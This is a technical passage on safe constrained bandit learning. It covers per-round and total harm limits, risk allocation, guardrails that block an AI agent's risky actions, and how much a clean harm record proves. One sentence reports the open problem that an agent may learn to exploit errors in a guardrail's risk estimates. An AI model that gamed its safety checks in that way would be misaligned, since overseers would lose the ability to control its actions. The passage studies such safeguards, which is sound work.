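The algorithms differ in how they explore. Amani and colleagues separate exploration from exploitation, and their regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Moradipari and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which draws plausible weights at random and acts on them. Their regret is of order $m^{3/2}\sqrt{T}/\tau$ with $m$ features. The version by Pacchiano and colleagues picks the action in the safe set with the highest optimistic reward, again with inflated reward widths, and its regret is of order

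$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right)m\sqrt{T}.$$

In their simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this method had lower regret than Thompson sampling at every limit and met the constraint.

When actions are described by features, the stricter, arm-level limit is sometimes easier to compute with. If the actions lie on finitely many lines from the safe action, the arm-level algorithm needs only a simple search along each line. The policy-level version has to search over mixes of actions, which can be intractable even for the same set.

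### Accepting a few violations

When the arms are unrelated and no earlier data exist, a learner can still keep the arm-level limit in nearly every round. Doubly optimistic methods, such as the one by Chen and colleagues described earlier, use optimistic estimates of both cost and reward. They rule out an arm only when the lower confidence bound on its cost exceeds the limit. A simple version then plays the remaining arm with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

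With the yes-or-no intervals and error probability used above for OPB, the learner needs about 160 plays to rule out the bold arm. Those plays cause about 40 harms, 24 more than the limit allows. The number depends heavily on how far the arm is over the limit:

| Harm rate of the unsafe arm | Plays before the learner rules it out | Harms above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 24 |
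| 0.11 | More than 10,000 | 100 over the run |

The learner quickly identifies very dangerous arms, but it can keep playing an arm slightly over the limit for the entire run. This is tolerable if the damage is proportional to the excess, but not if a single harm could be fatal.

Regret alone is a misleading measure of this method. After 160 bold rounds, the learner plays the cautious arm and finishes with a reward of about 4,060, slightly more than the benchmark of 4,000 because of the unsafe plays. Chen and colleagues therefore measure violations separately. Pacchiano and colleagues report that, for a version with a cumulative constraint, Chen and colleagues (2022) bound regret by order $(\log T)^2$ and total violation by an amount that grows more slowly than T.

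OPB also plays the bold arm, about 75 times in the earlier calculation, but nobody's expected harm exceeds 0.10 before the draw. Under the doubly optimistic method, the learner picks the bold arm for certain in those 160 rounds, so each of those people faces a risk of 0.25. This method is attractive for harms that heal, because it needs no safe arm and soon settles on the right arm, but it would be hard to defend for irreversible harms.

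### Limits on the cost that occurs

Even an arm with a safe average can have bad rounds. Dragazis and Pacchiano limit these directly, in a model where the learner chooses a dose and the dose scales both the average cost and its random variation. Let $g$ be the effect of the dose, from 0 for no dose to 1 for a full one, $c$ the mean cost at full dose, and $\xi$ the noise. The cost that occurs is

$$C = g\,(c + \xi).$$

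It exceeds the limit when $\xi$ is greater than $\tau/g - c$. The noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some scale $\kappa$:

$$\Pr(\xi \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-\epsilon^2/(2\kappa^2)}.$$

The right-hand side equals the tolerated failure probability $\delta$ when $\epsilon = \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$. The dose is therefore safe if $\tau/g - c$ is at least that large, or

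$$g\left(c + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau.$$

A limit on expected cost would require only $gc \le \tau$. The extra term allows for bad luck. For the bold treatment with $c = 0.25$, a noise scale of 0.1 and a limit of 0.10, the two rules allow very different doses. The last column assumes that the noise is exactly normal.

| Rule | Largest dose effect | Reward per round | Share of rounds over the limit |
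|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 50% |
| $\delta$ = 1% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.1% |
| $\delta$ = 0.01% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.001% |

A learner whose expected cost equals the limit exceeds that limit in actual cost in half of all rounds. Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ to 1% reduces the reward by more than half. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by only about another fifth, because the reward depends on $\delta$ through the square root of a logarithm.

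The operator needs a sound value for $\kappa$, because a value that is too small leaves the limit unprotected. If the operator knows only that the cost at full dose lies between 0 and 1, the safe value is 0.5, which lowers the largest dose effect at $\delta$ = 1% from 0.18 to 0.06. When the noise doesn't depend on the action, the rule reduces to an expected-cost limit with a fixed margin subtracted, so the operator can run an expected-cost method with a lower threshold.

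The mean cost $c$ is also unknown, so the algorithm replaces it with an upper confidence bound for the current person's features. It then gives the largest safe dose if the optimistic reward is positive. The estimates add a second failure probability, $\delta'$. Bad luck can cause isolated breaches even when the estimates are perfect, while an error in the estimates can make the learner choose excessive doses for many rounds.

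Regret is of order $m\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and the bound doesn't depend on $\delta$. A stricter $\delta$ still lowers the learner's reward, but regret doesn't measure this loss because the benchmark has to meet the same limit, so its reward falls too.

### The August 2026 comparison

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with a baseline that limits only expected cost. In their synthetic tests, people had 5 or 10 random features, and each configuration ran for 10,000 rounds with five random seeds. At limits from 0.1 to 1.0, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. The baseline exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the lowest limit and 13% at the highest.

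This difference reflects the two definitions of safety more than the quality of the algorithms. The baseline was built for expected cost and wasn't designed to keep the limit it breaks, and Dragazis and Pacchiano caution that a direct comparison isn't entirely appropriate. Its violation rate is below the 50% in the dose example, probably because about half of the simulated people have a negative mean cost, so the limit often doesn't restrict the dose.

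The result is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on an expected-cost guarantee to prevent individual accidents. The comparison includes violations but not the reward each method earned, so it doesn't show how much reward the protection sacrifices. The description of the experiment also omits the value of $\delta$, so we can't check the 0.02% rate against a target. A rate far below the target would suggest that the learner could have used higher doses.

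A second test used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. The features came from a language model's numerical summary of the previous five time steps. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as correct, so that they had a known truth to test against. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can learn from realistic features, but not that it would keep a real battery below a given temperature.

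### Why a price cannot keep a per-round limit

The price-based methods for total budgets react to harm after it occurs. A learner that starts with a price of zero plays the bold arm in the first round, at an expected cost of 0.25, and breaks both expected-cost limits before the first update. Raising the price afterwards reduces later costs, which controls the average. Even price methods that bound positive-part violation limit only the sum of the excesses over the run.

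A better starting penalty doesn't solve the problem, since no fixed penalty produces the three-to-one mix by itself. A high reward can also outweigh a finite penalty. At a penalty of 2.1 per unit of harm, the cautious arm wins in the running example with a score of 0.295. A new arm with a reward of 1 and a harm rate of 0.30 would score 0.37, so the learner would choose it even though its harm rate is three times the limit.

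To keep the limit in each round, the learner has to exclude such choices before it draws an arm. OPB does this by solving a version of the linear program for the total-budget benchmark, with confidence bounds in place of the true rewards and costs. A price can help with the calculation. Write $u^r(a)$ for an arm's optimistic reward and $u^c(a)$ for its pessimistic cost. Pacchiano and colleagues use the equivalent problem

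$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_a\ \left[u^r(a) + \lambda\left(\tau - u^c(a)\right)\right].$$

Suppose that partway through a run, the cautious arm has an optimistic reward of 0.6 and a pessimistic cost of 0.20, while the bold arm has 1.0 and 0.40. The minimum is at a price of 3, where the null and cautious arms tie. The limit then fixes the mix at half null and half cautious, which has a pessimistic cost of exactly 0.10.

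Under a per-round limit, the Lagrange multiplier is only a tool for solving the problem. The computer can try any number of values before anyone is exposed to an arm and discard the result after the round. A multiplier for a total budget has to carry over between rounds, because it reflects how much of the budget the learner has used. With a per-round limit, past usage matters only because observing it improves the estimates.

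With one limit and a few arms, the learner can find the best mix by checking each arm alone and every pair, without using a Lagrange multiplier. With $m$ limits, the best mix uses at most $m+1$ arms, and for large problems an iterative solver that adjusts the multipliers may be faster. If the solver stops slightly early, it can return a mix that is over the limit, for example one with a pessimistic cost of 0.104. The learner should check for this before drawing an arm and, if necessary, move a little probability to the null arm.

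Adding a filter after an existing price-based learner to dilute any unsafe proposal with the null arm keeps the policy-level limit, but can lose a lot of reward. For example, suppose a learner knows the arms' rewards and harm rates and starts with a price of zero. It proposes the bold arm, and the filter turns this into 40% bold and 60% null, with an expected harm rate of exactly 0.10. Because the filtered mix does not persistently exceed the limit, the price stays near zero and the learner keeps proposing the bold arm. Over 10,000 rounds it earns about 3,200, less than the cautious arm alone would earn. With the same information, the learner would earn 5,000 if it applied the limit when choosing the mix.

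## Combining a budget with per-round limits and checking the record

A learner that keeps the chance of harm at 1% in every round still causes 100 harms on average over 10,000 rounds. Keeping the chance of any harm during the run below 5% requires a per-round chance of about 5 in a million, as calculated earlier, so an operator has to set the two limits separately.

### One failure probability for every round together

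Hou and colleagues, whose learner splits a set of items until it can show that each part is safe, call their requirement "probably anytime-safe". If $S_t$ is the set chosen in round $t$, the requirement is

$$\Pr\left(S_t \text{ is safe for every } t \le T\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

They object to the more common per-round guarantee because a fixed $\delta$ allows about $\delta T$ unsafe choices. Suppose the running example has a limit of 0.10 on the chosen arm's expected cost, and the learner may break it with probability 5% in each round. The learner can then meet the guarantee by playing the bold arm with probability 5% from the start, without any evidence that it is safe. That allows 500 unsafe choices over the run, although about 160 are enough to rule the arm out.

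The remedy is to give each round its own failure probability $\delta_t$, with the sum over all rounds at most $\delta$. When the failures are estimation errors, the number of plays needed to certify an arm grows only with $\ln(1/\delta_t)$. Going from 5% per round to 5% across all 10,000 rounds raises that number about fourfold.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Play sets so small that they are safe whatever their items turn out to be, until the learner has seen every item twice.
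2. Among the sets that the data have not yet shown to be unsafe, find the one with the highest optimistic reward.
3. Go through its items in order, adding each to the current part if the pessimistic risk stays below the threshold, and starting a new part otherwise.
4. Play each part in a round of its own, then update the estimates.

Only the pessimistic estimates in step 3 depend on $\delta$, so the learner can consider a promising set long before it can play the whole set.

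In a test with ten items and sets of up to three, the learner's reward rose slowly until about round 1.5 million, when it could certify the best safe set. An algorithm with no safety check chose an unsafe set almost every time. The requirement also can't be too strict, because regret grows in proportion to the run length T if $\delta$ shrinks exponentially with T.

"Safe" here describes the choice of a set, not its outcome. Hou and colleagues measure a set's risk by the variance of its reward, so a safe set can still yield a low reward in some rounds.

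### Dividing a risk budget among rounds

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and spacecraft often start from a limit on the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole trip. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a method called risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008. The planner divides the trip's permitted risk $\Delta$ into shares $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, one for each constraint at each time step. By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality,

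$$\Pr(\text{any failure}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr(\text{failure } i) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i \le \Delta.$$

This holds however the failures depend on each other.

Equal shares are the simplest choice, but they can waste most of the permitted risk. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at corners but not on straights, so a good driver takes nearly all the risk at corners.

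An AI agent's actions can differ in the same way. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 500 need network access and each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, while the rest are harmless. Splitting a 5% risk budget equally across all 10,000 actions limits each to a risk of 5 in a million, which blocks all 500. Splitting it among only those 500 permits them all, and the chance of any serious harm is still just under 5%.

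Ono and colleagues measured the difference in 100 simulated trials of a vehicle steering around an obstacle in ten time steps, with a permitted risk of 1%. They placed the obstacle at random in each trial. Cost here means control effort.

| Method | Chance of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Optimised shares | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
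| Planning on 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

Equal shares used only a fiftieth of the permitted risk. Optimising the shares lowered the cost by 8% but required much more computation. The sampling method had the lowest cost because it broke the limit.

The union bound is cautious. If failures are independent and the permitted risk is 1%, the true risk is still above 0.99%. The gap is much larger when the same event would break many constraints at once. With 100 identical constraints, the true risk is a hundredth of the permitted risk. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) avoids the bound by computing with the joint probability, and its comparison on a simulated unicycle shows how conservative the bound is. Planners still use the union bound, which is simpler. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain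 Selection* (2026), for example, uses it to replace a joint constraint with individual ones and chooses each one's share of the risk while the system runs.

For a bandit learner, a 5% limit on the chance of any harm amounts to the total budget of 0.05 mentioned earlier. In the running example, the best use of that budget is a single cautious round, which earns 0.4. A limit this strict makes sense only for severe harms that the useful arms rarely cause.

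With a risk budget, the learner also has to deduct for each action before taking it, using an upper estimate of the action's harm probability. With an ordinary budget, the learner deducts for harms after they occur, but under a risk budget the run has already failed once a harm appears in the record.

### A harm threshold for each action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI agent acts and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C. The system considers many theories of how the world works and weights each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the data. The cautious version of the guardrail has three steps:

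1. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories.
2. Find the highest harm probability that any of these theories gives the proposed action.
3. Block the action if that probability exceeds C.

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list for the entire run. The guarantee on the estimates therefore covers the whole run, but the threshold C still applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of harm over 25 actions would be 93%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.002.

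Their experiment shows the same problem. It used a ten-armed bandit that "explodes" and ends the episode if a reward is too high, with at most 25 rounds per episode. Even a guardrail that knew the true harm probabilities had a high death rate at C = 0.1, though it had almost no deaths at small values of C. The threshold of 0.1 was too loose for a run of that length, so better estimates would not have helped.

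Estimating the risk of harm caused further problems. The experiment had 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so a 5% failure probability requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. As $\alpha$ approached zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. When $\alpha$ was large, its risk estimates were usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of one half. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the possibility that an agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

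In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study a system that predicts facts about the world and withholds an answer if releasing it would increase the predicted risk of harm too much. They measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. They set one threshold for the increase from each answer and a separate one for the increase from the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers.

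Meeting the first threshold doesn't guarantee meeting the second. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the increases add up, the odds become about 22,000 times as high, which turns a risk of one in a million into one of about 2%. The 2026 paper therefore separately assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within the deployment-level limit.

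*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead treats each complete run as one unit. It sets an agent's safety threshold from the losses in past runs, and its guarantee covers the average loss of a future run. Actions within a run may depend on each other, but the past and future runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That assumption fails if the agent or its tasks change after calibration.

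### Setting three limits together

For ordinary harms, which heal and don't need a risk budget, an operator can combine three limits: a ceiling on each action's harm rate, a cap on harms in any recent stretch of rounds, and a cap on total harms. In the running example, the operator could allow only arms with a harm rate of at most 0.30, at most 150 harms in any 1,000 consecutive rounds, and at most 1,000 harms in all. The table applies these limits to the expected number of harms under four schedules, the last of which includes a new arm with a harm rate of 0.50.

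| Schedule | Highest harm rate of any arm | Most harms in 1,000 rounds | Total harms | Limit it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-to-one mix | 0.25 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| Bold for 2,500 rounds, then cautious | 0.25 | 250 | 1,000 | Window cap |
| 35% bold, 65% cautious | 0.25 | 120 | 1,200 | Total |
| New arm in 4% of rounds, otherwise cautious | 0.50 | 68 | 680 | Ceiling |

Radiation rules combine limits in a similar way.

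An operator can choose the numbers in this order:

1. Remove actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, or give them a separate risk budget as described above.
2. Set the total, with a hard stop.
3. Set the ceiling on each action above the average rate that the total allows. A ceiling of 0.10 in this example would leave only the cautious arm, which uses half the total.
4. Choose a window about as long as the time over which harms make each other worse, such as the time a repair crew needs to catch up.
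5. Set the cap high enough that an acceptable schedule rarely reaches it by chance.
6. Simulate the learner with all the limits switched on.

The cap of 150 is high enough that the steady mix is unlikely to exceed it by chance. The mix averages 100 harms per 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the chance that any window in the run exceeds 150 is below 0.3%. A learner that plays only the bold arm reaches 150 harms after about 600 rounds.

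A shorter window needs a looser cap relative to the average. With a window of 100 rounds, the cap must be about 25 to keep the chance of a false alarm over the run below 5%. But the bold arm also averages 25 over 100 rounds, so that cap would be slow to detect that arm. The window should also move forward with each round, because fixed blocks have the same gap at their boundaries as fixed five-year periods for radiation doses.

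The operator can enforce the limits by putting a check between the learner and the action. Before each round, the check removes any arm whose pessimistic harm rate is above the ceiling. It then plays the null arm if there have already been 150 harms in the last 999 rounds, or 1,000 in the run so far. The two counts don't depend on the learner's estimates, so these two limits hold even if the learner is badly wrong about an arm.

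The learner should also take the cap into account. With a step size of 0.01, the learner from earlier sections whose price starts at zero would alternate between 600 bold rounds and 400 forced null rounds until the price reached 2, and its reward would fall from about 4,400 to 4,040. Starting the price near 2 avoids nearly all of this loss because the learner then seldom reaches the cap.

### What a clean record proves

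Counting harms is enough to check the total and the window cap, but the ceiling limits a probability, which the record can only bound. If the bold arm caused 625 harms in 2,500 plays, its harm rate is below 0.27 with 95% confidence, within the ceiling of 0.30. An arm with one harm in ten plays could have a rate as high as 0.39, which is above the ceiling.

When there are no harms at all, the calculation is simple. A system with harm probability $p$ per round gets through $n$ independent rounds without harm with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

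$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 harmless rounds, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the rate were that high, the next 10,000 rounds would have a 95% chance of including at least one harm. A single harmless run is therefore very weak evidence that the next run will be harmless.

| Harm rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Rounds needed with no harm | Rounds needed with one harm |
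|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 in a million | 600,000 | 950,000 |

These numbers rest on the assumption that every round has the same harm probability. A bandit learner breaks that assumption because it changes which arms it plays. If it played one arm only 100 times, a clean record shows only that this arm's harm rate is below about 3%, even if the other 9,900 rounds were also harmless. An operator who expects the learner to use that arm more in future should judge the arm on those 100 plays.

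Rounds may also share a cause of harm. If a faulty instruction makes an agent dangerous for a whole run, 10,000 rounds under a correct instruction count as one observation of that risk, so it is better to count runs. Showing that fewer than 5% of runs include a harm takes 59 runs without one. At 10,000 rounds each, that is 590,000 rounds, almost the same number as in the last row of the table.

Missed harms and selective reporting weaken the evidence further. If monitoring detects only half of all harms, the upper bound from 10,000 clean rounds doubles to 6 in 10,000. If a company runs 20 systems that each have a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, on average one of them will finish 10,000 rounds with a clean record. The company can't use that record alone as evidence that this system is safer than the others.

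Testing under harder conditions can reduce the number of test rounds needed. If a test makes harm 100 times as likely as in ordinary use, 6,000 clean test rounds would support a harm rate below 5 in a million in ordinary use. But the operator needs separate evidence for the factor of 100. If the true factor is 10, the same test supports only a rate below 5 in 100,000, so the chance of harm over 10,000 rounds could be as high as about 40%.
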